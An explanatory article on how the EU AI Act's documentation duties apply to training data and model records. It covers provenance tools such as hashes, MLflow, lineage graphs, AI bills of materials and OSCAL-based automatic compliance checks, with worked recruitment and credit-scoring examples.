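# Dataset and training records as evidence for AI compliance documentation

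## What must AI developers document, and why record it during training?

AI compliance documentation is the set of files a developer uses to show regulators, customers and auditors how it built a machine-learning system and whether the system complies with the law. For years these files were voluntary, and engineers who wrote them mostly did so after the work was finished. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, makes some of this documentation a legal requirement. Support has also grown for having the software that prepares the data and trains the model record what it does as it runs, and for using those records as evidence. This training-time evidence usually consists of data versions, settings, software versions and test results.

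A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. Software sets these during training by repeatedly giving the model examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the target, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. A finished model can have billions of parameters, and an inspector can learn almost nothing from them about which examples produced them, so the model's history has to come from records.

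The AI Act puts most of the paperwork on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a provider as the company, person or public body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider carries out this assessment itself for many systems, but for some it is done by a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has authorised for the task. "Auditor" is a broader term for anyone who examines the evidence without having built the system, including a notified body's engineer, a government inspector, a customer's risk team or the provider's own internal audit department.

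### From raw data to a released model

Recruitment software is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through the duties for it with the development and compliance teams of an Italian bank. Their system relies on models from other companies. For a simpler example, suppose a company trains its own model to score job applications.

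**Collecting the data.** The company gathers, say, ten years of job applications and a record of who was hired. An auditor may later ask about data provenance, meaning where the applications came from, on what terms the company holds them, and what anyone has done to them since. Because they contain personal data, the auditor will also want to know why the company originally collected them.

The answers are useful only if they refer to a specific file. Engineers identify the file with a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. With the common formula SHA-256, the fingerprint is 64 characters long whatever the file's size, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. If the company records the hash in March and an auditor computes the same hash from the archived file in September, the file has not changed in between. The hash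 does not show whether the applications in the file are genuine.

**Cleaning and splitting.** Engineers remove duplicates, repair or drop incomplete entries, add labels, and then split the data. Under the Act's definitions, training data are used to fit the model's parameters. Validation data are used to tune the settings that training does not adjust, and to catch overfitting, where a model memorises its examples instead of learning a pattern that applies to new ones. Testing data are used to check performance independently before release.

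An auditor may ask which entries the engineers dropped and under what rule. A rule that discards every application with a gap in employment, for instance, discards applications from many parents. The auditor may also ask whether the same applicant appears in both the training and the test data, since that inflates the test score. The answers to both questions are in short scripts that an engineer may edit several times a week, so the auditor needs to know which version ran.

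For training, the team chooses settings such as the number of passes over the data, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and the starting value for the random-number generator. At intervals, the software saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy the work and the team can choose the best version afterwards. The auditor asks which data, code and settings produced each checkpoint, and how many other runs the team discarded.

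Repeating a training run is a poor substitute for recording it. Processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. These differences accumulate, so a second run with identical settings can end with slightly different parameters. For a large model, a second run is also very expensive.

**Testing.** The team measures how often the model scores applications correctly, overall and for separate groups such as women and men. An auditor will want to know which checkpoint the team tested, whether anyone had already used the test data to adjust the model, how many failed tests came before the one in the report, and who answers for the result. A digital signature helps with the last question. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the report's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder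 of the secret key signed exactly this text, though not that the text is true.

**Release.** The company packages one checkpoint with the surrounding software and puts it on the market. Comparing two hashes shows in seconds whether the file on the customer's server is the one the team tested, provided somebody recorded the tested file's hash. If the company retrains the model a year later on new applications, every question from the first step onward applies again to the new version.

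### The duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's fullest documentation duties apply to high-risk systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education or biometric identification, or AI with a safety role in products already covered by the EU product law in Annex I, such as medical devices. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed Articles 10, 11, 12, 17 and 18. It also changed some wording in Articles 10, 11 and 17, but not in Articles 12 and 18.

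The current text of Article 10, which the European Commission's *Article 10* reproduces, requires providers to manage their training, validation and testing data with practices suited to the system's purpose. These practices cover design choices, the data's origin and collection, preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning, and assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Providers must also assess whether enough suitable data exist, look for harmful biases, address those they find, and list any gaps that prevent compliance. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

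A pipeline can record some of this automatically, for example that a cleaning script removed 4,000 rows. But a person has to state and defend the assumptions, such as that past hiring decisions are a fair measure of who was a good candidate.

The 2026 amendment also affects what evidence will survive. A paragraph of Article 10 used to allow providers to look for bias using specially protected personal data, such as data on ethnic origin or health. The amendment moved that permission to a new Article 4a, which covers more kinds of AI. The provider may use such data only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must record who had access and why the processing was strictly necessary, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An auditor who arrives after the deletion cannot repeat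 the bias test on the original data and has to rely on what the provider recorded while it still held them.

Article 11 requires providers to draw up technical documentation before a system goes on the market and to keep it up to date afterwards. This file describes the system and shows that it meets the legal requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, it must give authorities and notified bodies "the necessary information in a clear and comprehensive form" to judge compliance. The minimum contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, include test logs and test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed.

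The amendment made a small change to Article 11. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) could already use a simplified form, and the new text extends that option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME category but are not large. Notified bodies must accept the form. The amendment did not change the timing or the Annex IV minimum.

The European Commission's *Article 17* requires the provider to have a quality management system, a body of written policies and procedures that the company follows. Of the thirteen aspects it lists, four matter most for training records: test procedures "before, during and after" development, with their frequency; procedures for every operation on data, from acquisition to retention; record-keeping; and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. The effort may be proportionate to the size of the company. For tests during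 development, a dated record from the second month of a project can show that the team tested the model then, as its own procedures demanded, which a report from the last month cannot show by itself.

*Article 18*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep these records available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market: the technical documentation, the quality-management documentation, any changes that a notified body approved, the notified body's decisions, and the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider formally states that the system complies. Member states must also decide what happens to the records if the provider goes bankrupt within that time.

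Datasets, checkpoints and raw training logs are not on the list, so a provider has to keep them for ten years under Article 18 only where they form part of the documentation, as test logs do. The provider could delete a dataset but keep the file that records its hash, and nobody could then recompute the hash.

### Why Article 12 is not a training-log rule

Guides to the Act often apply Article 12, titled "Record-keeping", to training records. The aai-institute's *Record keeping*, for example, reads the duty too broadly when it lists experiment tracking and data versioning among the practices that serve Article 12. It includes them because they let a developer trace unwanted behaviour back to the data behind it, which is sound engineering advice.

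The European Commission's *Article 12* covers the finished system. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, so that people can trace how they function. The logs must cover events that help to identify a risk or a substantial modification, to monitor the system after its release, or to let the organisations that use it supervise its operation. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has reached the market. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, the logs must at least record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result, none of which exist while a model is in training.

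*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* also treats Article 12 as concerning a system's use. It describes current logs as records of inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper finds these insufficient and proposes adding traces of how people delegate to a system and oversee it. The retention periods also support this reading. Article 12 logs have a separate rule in Article 19, which requires keeping them for at least six months, while the technical documentation must be kept for ten years.

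The Act does not define "lifetime", which leaves some doubt about what Article 12 covers. If a provider retrains a system that customers are already using, and the retraining affects compliance in a way the original assessment did not foresee, it can amount to a substantial modification. Article 12 seems to cover logging that event. For the first training run, before release, the legal reason to keep records has to come from Articles 10, 11 and 17.

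### General-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform many different tasks. Its provider has separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results; give information to companies that build the model into their own systems; adopt a policy for complying with copyright law; and publish a summary of the training content. The technical documentation stays private, but the provider hands it over on request to the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI supervision, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

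artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents. They include the architecture, the number of parameters, the key design choices, the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained, selected and filtered the data. Providers must also document the computation used in training (often as a count of arithmetic operations), the training time, and the energy consumption, which they may estimate from the computation if they did not measure it. Automatic logging readily captures these last figures, and the Commission can specify how providers should measure them so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable".

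For models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, Annex XI also requires a description of evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies, unless the model carries systemic risk.

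This division of duties leaves a gap for companies in the middle of the supply chain. Punzi and colleagues examine a bank's recruitment system that uses general-purpose models from outside suppliers with no further training. The system's provider has no training run of its own to record, yet it must show that the whole system meets the high-risk requirements. They conclude that missing information from suppliers may keep such a provider from collecting the evidence it needs. They base this on an analysis of the law and one abstract design, and they still plan to study empirically how often suppliers withhold the information.

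Article 25, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers, including suppliers of AI models, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Breaches can now lead to fines. How much a supplier must reveal about training will depend a good deal on those contracts.

### When the duties apply

Secondary accounts differ on when the EU adopted the amending regulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The official text records the Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

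The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The regulation cites late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as reasons for the delay. The standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament briefing.

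The requirements for AI in products may still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people equally well. In those cases it may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include every high-risk duty described above. Machinery is no longer directly subject to these articles and will get equivalent requirements under its own regulation.

Providers of general-purpose models have had no such delay. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transition until August 2027 for models already on the market. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate or fine these providers during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can do both, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the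 law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

December 2027 sounds like ample time, but what counts is the date on which a system reaches the market, whenever its training took place. A recruitment model that a company trains in 2026 and first sells in January 2028 needs a full technical file, with an account of data that somebody collected and cleaned two years earlier or more. Systems already on the market before the deadline are exempt until their provider makes a significant change to the design. From then on the provider owes the complete documentation, possibly for work by people who have since left. (Providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

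### Writing it afterwards or recording it as it happens

Researchers proposed standard documents for datasets and models before the AI Act. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, adapted a practice from the electronics industry, where a component comes with a sheet that describes its properties. The paper lists questions for dataset makers about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses suit it and which do not. Annex IV still uses the word "datasheets" for its description of training data. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a similar short document for trained models. A model card states the intended use and breaks down the test results by group, so that readers can see poor performance for some people even when the average is good.

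*FactSheets* (2018), by Matthew Arnold and colleagues at IBM, came closer to the language of compliance by adapting the supplier's declaration of conformity for AI services. Manufacturers in other industries use this declaration to state that a product meets a standard. All three proposals began as forms for people to fill in, but IBM's later work on FactSheets moved towards collecting the facts from each team, and partly from software, as a model passed from development into use.

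A form completed at the end of a project can only draw on the information that remains. In the recruitment example, the company's applicant database has changed every night since the engineers copied it, a software library has gone through three versions, and the failed runs were deleted to save money on storage. The engineer who chose the cleaning rule may remember the reason for it but not the exact rule. A team that knows which run succeeded will also tend to describe the project as a straight path to that run. A record made during the work does not prevent dishonesty, but it preserves the versions used and the order of events before anyone knows how the project will turn out.

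Articles 10, 11, 17 and 18 do not require a provider to make such records automatically. A provider may lawfully write the whole technical file in the last week before release, if it can still recover the information the file must contain. Automatic records make that information easier to supply and help the provider meet its duty to keep the file current. Without them, a company that retrains its model every month would have to reconstruct the model's history every month.

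Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because the purpose was to make dataset creators think about what they were doing, preferably before they collected any data. Their objection is strong for the parts of Article 10 that call for judgement. A log can show that the company trained on ten years of its own hiring decisions, but someone still has to ask whether those decisions were fair.

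## How does a training pipeline record what it does?

A training pipeline is the chain of programs that turns raw data into a tested model. No single program holds the whole history of a run, because the code is in one system, the data is in another, and some settings exist only in a machine's memory during training. To record a run, a team has to copy a few facts from each place at the right moment and store them together.

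### What the tools record, and when

Engineers keep their code in a version-control system, usually Git. When they save a set of changes, Git creates a commit, a snapshot of the code identified by a hash. A recording tool copies the current commit's hash when a training run starts. If an engineer edits the code and starts training without committing the change, the record identifies the previous version instead of the code that ran. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, suggest that tools could also track the differences between versions of the code, so that such edits are recorded.

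Git handles large files badly, so many teams version their data with a companion tool, DVC. DVC keeps each data file in separate storage, under a name computed from the file's contents, and leaves a small pointer to it in Git. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that one commit then identifies the exact bytes of every input. The team has to version the data before training starts, because a live database may change within an hour.

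A training pipeline records its settings and results in an experiment tracker. MLflow, a widely used open-source tracker, gives each run an identifier and stores the run's parameters, metrics and artifacts under it. Parameters, such as the size of each adjustment to the model, are usually logged at the start, while metrics, such as the current error, are logged throughout training. Artifacts are files that the run produces, including checkpoints and charts. The engineer can write a line of code to log each value or switch on autologging, which collects the common ones automatically. *Gypscie* (2026), which describes a platform for managing models and datasets, uses autologging to capture metrics at every epoch, or full pass through the training data.

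According to MLflow's documentation, a dataset entry contains a name, a digest (MLflow's term for a hash), the source, and optionally the column types and summary statistics such as the number of rows. Engineers can log the training, validation and test data separately and label each one. For a dataset on somebody else's server, MLflow offers a metadata-only entry, whose digest covers the name, source and column types but not the data itself, so the data could change while the digest stayed the same. Databricks' *Log Inputs*, which documents the interface for sending dataset entries to MLflow, lists the digest as optional, so an entry may have no hash.

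The software environment and the hardware matter because a library update can change a model's results even when the team's code stays the same. *Workflow Cards* (2026) proposes a compact, structured summary of a run that includes the operating system, the hardware, a snapshot of all software dependencies, the start and end times, and the repository and commit. Most of these values are available when the run begins, but memory and processor use must be measured during the run. The card uses a tilde to mark any value that nobody captured. This helps auditors because an empty field in most forms could mean either "none" or "unknown".

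The same paper reports a test of how much of this information the usual documents already contain. The researchers gave a language model the model cards, data cards and workflow cards for five model-building projects and asked it questions about the projects. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.611 with all the cards and 0.265 without the workflow cards. However, the researchers wrote the questions themselves, and a language model invented the details of the runs. The drop therefore shows that model and data cards have little room for this kind of information, but not how well real projects record it.

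Several of these items correspond directly to what Annex IV requires. The aai-institute's *Technical Documentation* matches the experiment tracker to the required description of validation and test data. It matches the model registry, a catalogue of model versions, to the required description of the architecture and settings.

### How a lineage graph joins the records

A lineage graph connects records such as commit identifiers, data hashes and lists of metrics, which are of little use to an auditor separately. Most tools build the graph with PROV, a vocabulary that the web standards body W3C published in 2013. PROV has three basic concepts. An entity is a thing, such as a data file, a checkpoint or a report. An activity, such as cleaning or training, happens over a period and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software responsible for an activity.

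Named links connect files, training runs and people. A training run *used* a data file, a checkpoint *wasGeneratedBy* the training run, and the run *wasAssociatedWith* an engineer. Auditors need to trace a result back to what came before it, and the links run in that direction.

An ordinary tracker does not produce such a graph. Pina (2025) points out in *DLProv* that MLflow stores facts about each run but not the relationships between steps, so users cannot query it to find which data preparation led to the best test score. Pina developed DLProv, a rival suite that stores these relationships, but Padovani and colleagues also find MLflow weak on lineage. A converter called MLflow2PROV builds a PROV graph from MLflow and Git, but it cannot add what neither of them captured, which according to Pina often includes data preparation.

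*AI4EOSC* (2025) describes a research platform that assembles the graph automatically. When a developer commits code, the platform collects information about the software module and its training runs, including computing resources and MLflow metrics, and translates it into PROV.

### One run, from the data to the test score

Suppose the company with the recruitment model exports 50,000 past applications and trains on most of them. The table shows what its pipeline might record, using invented values and hashes cut to four characters.

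| Step | What it used | Other fields recorded | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Applicant database | Query, date, number of rows, engineer's name | Dataset version 3, hash 7b1e |
| Split | Dataset 7b1e | Code commit, random seed 17, sizes of the three parts | Training file 2c90 (40,000 rows), validation file d35a (5,000), test file 81f7 (5,000) |
| Training run 412 | Files 2c90 and d35a | Code commit, learning rate 0.001, 20 epochs, random seed 5, library versions, operating system, GPU model, start and end times | One checkpoint per epoch |
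| Selection | Checkpoints and validation scores from run 412 | Selection rule, engineer's name | Choice of the epoch 14 checkpoint, hash e6b8 |
| Test | Checkpoint e6b8 and file 81f7 | Commit of the test script, date, tester's name | Test report 05ad: 84.2% correct overall, with results for women and men |

The fields for the training run record its configuration, code commit, settings, computing environment and checkpoints. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) sets these as the minimum in its documentation scheme for clinical models.

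An auditor who wants to trace the 84.2 percent starts at the report. The graph links the report to the test, which used checkpoint e6b8 and test file 81f7. The checkpoint came from run 412, which used training file 2c90. Both data files came from the same split of dataset 7b1e, which a named engineer exported on a known date. At each step the auditor can hash the archived file and compare the result with the recorded hash.

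The auditor can also rerun the split. Unlike training, splitting a table is easy to repeat exactly, and the same code, library versions and seed should produce the same three files. If the hashes match, the auditor has confirmed that the split happened as recorded. Comparing applicant numbers in the training and test files shows whether anyone appears in both.

Pina carried out a similar trace on a real image-recognition model. The graph linked the finished model to its settings (100 epochs, a learning rate of 0.001), to the machine with its two graphics processors, and to two preparation steps applied to the original images. For the training data, the graph gave the location of a file in a folder named "temp_cifar100". Without a hash, an auditor who found a file there could not be sure that nobody had replaced it since.

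### Changing one row

Suppose that an engineer opens dataset version 3 and changes the outcome in row 23,817 from "rejected" to "hired". The dataset's hash is no longer 7b1e. The engineer then repeats the split with the same code and seed. If the script assigns rows by their position, each row goes into the same file as before, and only the file with the edited row gets a new hash. If that is the training file, the auditor knows that the edit affected the training data and that the company tested the old and new models on identical applications. If the engineer had deleted the row instead, the hashes would have been less informative, because a table of 49,999 rows shuffles differently and all three files would probably change.

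The hashes do not show how large the edit was, because correcting one outcome and forging 40,000 both produce a new hash for the training file. An auditor can find the changed rows in seconds by comparing the two versions of the file, but only if the company kept both versions and not just their hashes. The new model's hash does not help, since retraining on unchanged data can also produce a different model file.

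Hashing each row separately narrows the search. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes a tool that does this for training data. The developer adds one instruction where the program writes a record to disk, and the tool stores the record's hash with a link to its source. Comparing two lists of row hashes would show that row 23,817 changed, but not why the engineer changed it. Perhaps the company had hired the applicant after an appeal, or perhaps someone wanted better figures for one group. The records include the reason only if someone wrote it down, for example in a Git commit message.

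All of this assumes a hash of the whole file, but some tools hash only part of it. The source code of MLflow 3.3.1 contains a hash for evaluation datasets that covers only the number of rows, the column names and the contents of the first five and last five rows. (A comment in the code gives the number as twenty at each end, but the program uses five.) In a test file of 5,000 applications, someone could alter any of the other 4,990 without changing the hash. This method saves time on large tables and is good enough for telling experiments apart, but it is close to worthless as evidence that nobody changed the test data. A company that needs such evidence should store a full hash as well.

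### The AI bill of materials

A lineage graph describes how one company's model was made. Customers and authorities often want something simpler, a list of what is in the product. Manufacturers have long used bills of materials for this, and software companies adopted them to list a program's components. An AI bill of materials also lists datasets, models and training settings, in a format that software can read.

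SPDX and CycloneDX are the two dominant formats for software bills of materials (SBOMs). *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025) dates SPDX to 2010 and CycloneDX to 2017. The Linux Foundation maintains SPDX. OWASP, a software security organisation, created CycloneDX to help companies find weaknesses in their software supply chains.

SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added two sets of fields called profiles, which *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes. The AI profile covers a model's identity, version and licence, architecture and test metrics, training data and settings, and known limitations and risks. The Dataset profile covers a dataset's source, collection method, size and structure, preparation steps, intended uses, and known biases or sensitive content. In the recruitment example, the company would fill in an AI profile for checkpoint e6b8 and a Dataset profile for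 the applications.

Accounts of CycloneDX differ. Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, credit its machine-learning version with fields for model cards, training parameters, ethical considerations and data provenance, similar to those in SPDX. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared both formats with its own framework and found strong overlap for SPDX 3.0 in some categories but very little for CycloneDX 1.6. However, that framework is about security, including whether loading a model file can run harmful code and whether someone has compressed or modified the model since training. Neither format had proper fields for these questions in October 2025. CycloneDX's low score is therefore weak evidence of its value for a technical file under Annex IV, where data, settings and test results matter more. SPDX has the clearer advantage for datasets, because it has a separate profile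 for them.

Both formats determine where a statement goes and how a program reads it, but the statement's accuracy depends on the person or software that filled in the field.

### AIGen: filling in the form by software

Pepe and colleagues built AIGen to fill in SPDX 3.0 documents from records a team already has. It has four collectors, called builders. The MLflow collector reads versions, settings and metrics. The GitHub collector uses a language model to summarise training scripts and documentation. The other two read from public sharing sites. The Kaggle collector reads the column headers and descriptions of datasets without processing the raw files, and the Hugging Face collector reads model descriptions, licence tags and version information.

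A configuration file lists which collectors should try to fill each field, and in what order. If the first one fails or finds nothing, AIGen calls the next. A company with a different tracker can write its own collector as a plugin without changing the core code. AIGen finds and loads the plugin when it starts. At the end, AIGen checks the document against the SPDX rules and logs any missing required fields for a person to complete.

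This fallback makes the tool robust, but it can mix different kinds of evidence in one document. A learning rate copied from MLflow is a record of the run, while a description of the training that a language model inferred from a script is an interpretation. An auditor would need to know which fields came from which source.

The researchers tried AIGen on eight open-source projects, with a small language model running on their own equipment. Of the 124 fields it produced, they rated 59 percent as perfect and 32 percent as good, with only minor details missing. The remaining 9 percent had large gaps or factual errors. Settings and metrics from MLflow were consistently perfect. The mistakes were in the descriptive text, where the language model sometimes invented details or failed to keep track of information in long files. It also had difficulty describing a model's limitations, which often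 do not appear in the code.

The researchers added MLflow to the eight projects themselves, which favoured the tool because every project then had tidy records to draw on. They plan a trial with an industrial partner, where tidy records will be less certain. The paper's introduction also attributes signed records and negligible overhead to AIGen, but the work it cites for this describes AIBoMGen, a different tool.

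### What recording costs

Padovani and colleagues list the time and storage that recording takes among the reasons few teams do it thoroughly. Pina measured the added time by training two image-recognition models on a machine with two graphics processors (GPUs), ten times in each of three configurations: no recording, DLProv and MLflow. DLProv lengthened the runs by 0.5 to 1.4 percent and MLflow by 4.3 to 5.8 percent. Differences this small are hard to measure. In early trials of one model, the runs without recording took longer than those with DLProv, until Pina restricted the work to fifteen processor cores.

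There is less evidence for large runs. *yProv4ML* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) presents a library that writes PROV records from inside the training script, with commands modelled on MLflow's. The library has been used on up to 512 GPUs of Frontier, a supercomputer in the United States, but the paper's timing test covers only a small model that recognises handwritten digits. The paper lists lower overhead as a goal for future versions.

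Their paper on large-scale systems covers runs on 8 to 128 GPUs, with models of 100 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It reports that one record shrank from 39.8 megabytes to under 3 when the library moved long series of measurements out of the main text file and into compact formats. It doesn't report how much the recording slowed those runs. Pina's percentages, which come from two GPUs, may not apply to them, because hundreds of processes writing to shared storage can delay one another.

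Security rules can be a bigger obstacle than speed. Weights & Biases, a commercial tracker, sends its records over the internet during the run. Pina found that supercomputer compute nodes typically block such connections, and that administrators cannot always make an exception.

### Where the record breaks off

Much early work on a model happens in notebooks, documents in which an engineer runs short pieces of code one at a time and in any order. A saved notebook contains the final version of each piece. If the engineer runs a piece that removes 300 applications and then deletes that code, the applications stay removed and the notebook no longer shows why. Commands typed into a console disappear in much the same way. Padovani and colleagues plan to have yProv4ML save the full list of these commands with their output.

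Manual corrections to data are harder to catch, because someone may make them in a spreadsheet, where no training tool is running. The next hash will show that the file changed, but it is better to prohibit direct edits to data files and require every correction to be made in a script, with the reason in the commit message. Article 17 already requires written procedures for data management, which can include this rule.

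Other steps go unrecorded because nobody added recording instructions to the program that performs them. Some tools avoid this by tracking which files a program opens. *yProv4DV* (2026) does this for scripts that draw charts. According to *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026), ReproZip intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and so captures the files, libraries and settings it uses. Neither tool can record the work of a contractor who labels applications on its own computers. A record that a program read one file and wrote another also does not show that it processed the data correctly. The CompProv paper notes that Meta's internal lineage system, which covers billions of items, records which process produced a table but does not verify the process.

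The largest gap in the record occurs when another company trained the model, as with the bank that Punzi and colleagues studied. Padovani and colleagues note that MLflow does not trace the lineage of models from elsewhere, so users have to describe the origin in a custom tag. If the company using the model downloads it, it can hash the file and prove which version it received. If it only sends requests to the supplier's servers, it has no file to hash and must rely on the version name that the supplier gives.

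*ProvCards* (2026) offers a way to connect separate histories. Each card describes one entity, activity or agent, and cards can refer to one another even if different organisations made them with different software. A supplier could issue cards for its training data and training run, and the bank could link its own records to them. This is fairly simple technically, but the supplier has to be willing to issue the cards or have a contract that requires it to.

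## How are legal requirements turned into automatic checks?

A training record can show an auditor that a model scored 84.2 percent of test applications correctly, but not whether that is good enough. The AI Act rarely sets a numerical threshold. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 10 requires providers to look for possible biases. Compliance as code means writing such a requirement as a rule that software can test, for instance that the approval rate for women must be at least 80 percent of the rate for men. The pipeline then tests each newly trained model against the rule and stores the result.

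*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns legal requirements into automatic checks and produces compliance evidence as a byproduct of training. Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalítica, which develops the tool, and the paper declares this interest. The other three researchers work at a university in Madrid and declare none.

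### A format from US cloud security

The tool writes its results in OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language. NIST, the US standards institute, developed OSCAL so that organisations could exchange security paperwork as structured data. A security control is a single safeguard or requirement, such as a rule about who may log in to a system.

NIST's *Layers and Models* sorts OSCAL's document types into three layers. In the control layer, a catalog lists controls, and a profile selects and adapts the ones that apply to a certain kind of system. The implementation layer describes how a particular system meets them. The assessment layer holds the test plan, the results, and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the failures the owner still has to fix. The documents refer to one another, so a reader can trace a failed test back to the requirement behind it. Iorga and Nguyen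 (2025), in *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL*, compare the format to the standard shipping container, which ended the need to handle every cargo differently.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues give several reasons for extending OSCAL instead of inventing a format. Software already exists to read and validate OSCAL files. One file can refer to the AI Act, NIST's framework for AI risk and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, also uses OSCAL, and the researchers believe it requires the format for every authorisation.

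FedRAMP's figures contradict this last point. At the start of 2026, FedRAMP reported that it had processed more than 100 authorisations in the previous year under its established procedure, Rev5, and that none of the submissions used OSCAL. Cloud companies had sent in a few OSCAL submissions before then. OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) dates the first to 2022 and a shutdown of FedRAMP's OSCAL work to 2025.

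FedRAMP then proposed to make machine-readable files compulsory, with OSCAL as one accepted format. Most of the companies that commented had deep concerns. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) limited the full requirement to services in the programme's highest security class, starting in 2027. The current rules, summarised in FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, replace Word and Excel templates with simplified files in JSON, a common data format, or "in some cases" with optional OSCAL. They also abolish the plan of action and milestones, one of the two OSCAL documents that the Venturalítica tool generates.

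OSCAL is still worth building on because it is a public format that NIST maintains and existing software can read. However, FedRAMP's experience gives little reason to expect companies to adopt it.

### Policy, evidence and enforcement

The tool has three layers. The policy layer is a file of controls. A compliance officer writes it, and engineers store it next to the code. OSCAL already has places for a control's identifier and description, and Cilla Ugarte and colleagues add 16 properties for AI. The table groups these properties and shows values from the paper's example, a check for gender bias in credit data.

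| Purpose | Properties | Values in the gender check |
|---|---|---|
| Define the test | Metric, comparison operator, threshold, target (system, dataset or model) | Disparate impact, at least, 0.8 |
| Set when and how it runs | Lifecycle phase, evaluation method, evaluation window, enforcement mode, severity | Training phase, block, high severity |
| Link it to the company's risk management | Risk, treatment, policy, objective | Risk R-042, treatment T-017 |
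| Defend the threshold | Justification, criterion for accepting the remaining risk, record of consultation | "EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978)", ratio of at least 0.80 after mitigation |

Disparate impact is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by another's. If this ratio were 0.65 and the check failed, an auditor could follow the links from the failed check to the planned remedy (giving some training examples more weight), then to the risk of gender discrimination in lending, and then to the company's policy on that risk.

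The evidence layer collects facts about the run. An engineer wraps the training code in one instruction and adds another that names the data and the policy file. Seven probes then record the library functions the script calls, hashes of the data and the model, a bill of materials, the software environment, hardware use, carbon emissions, and the enforcement of the checks. Most of this resembles what an experiment tracker collects.

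For each control, the enforcement layer finds the metric in a library of 104 functions, computes it, and compares the result with the threshold to reach a verdict. It records the measured value as an "observation" and the verdict as a "finding". A failure also creates a risk entry and an open item in the plan of action.

When a check fails, the software's response depends on the control's enforcement mode. In monitor mode it only logs the failure. In warn mode it also sends an alert, and in block mode it stops the pipeline with an error. The same bad ratio can therefore end a training run or only be logged, so an auditor has to read the mode together with the threshold.

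Before a run ends, the tool validates its results file against NIST's official template. This confirms that the required fields are present and correctly formed, but not that the numbers in them are accurate.

### Credit scoring with five controls

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried the tool on credit scoring, which Annex III lists as a high-risk use. They trained a simple statistical model on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loans, and wrote five controls.

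| Stage | Control | Result | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Class balance | 0.429 | Minimum 0.20 | Pass |
| Before training | Disparate impact, gender | 0.818 | Minimum 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Disparate impact, age | 0.286 | Minimum 0.50 | Fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | Minimum 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Difference between women's and men's predicted rates | 0.012 | Maximum 0.10 | Pass |

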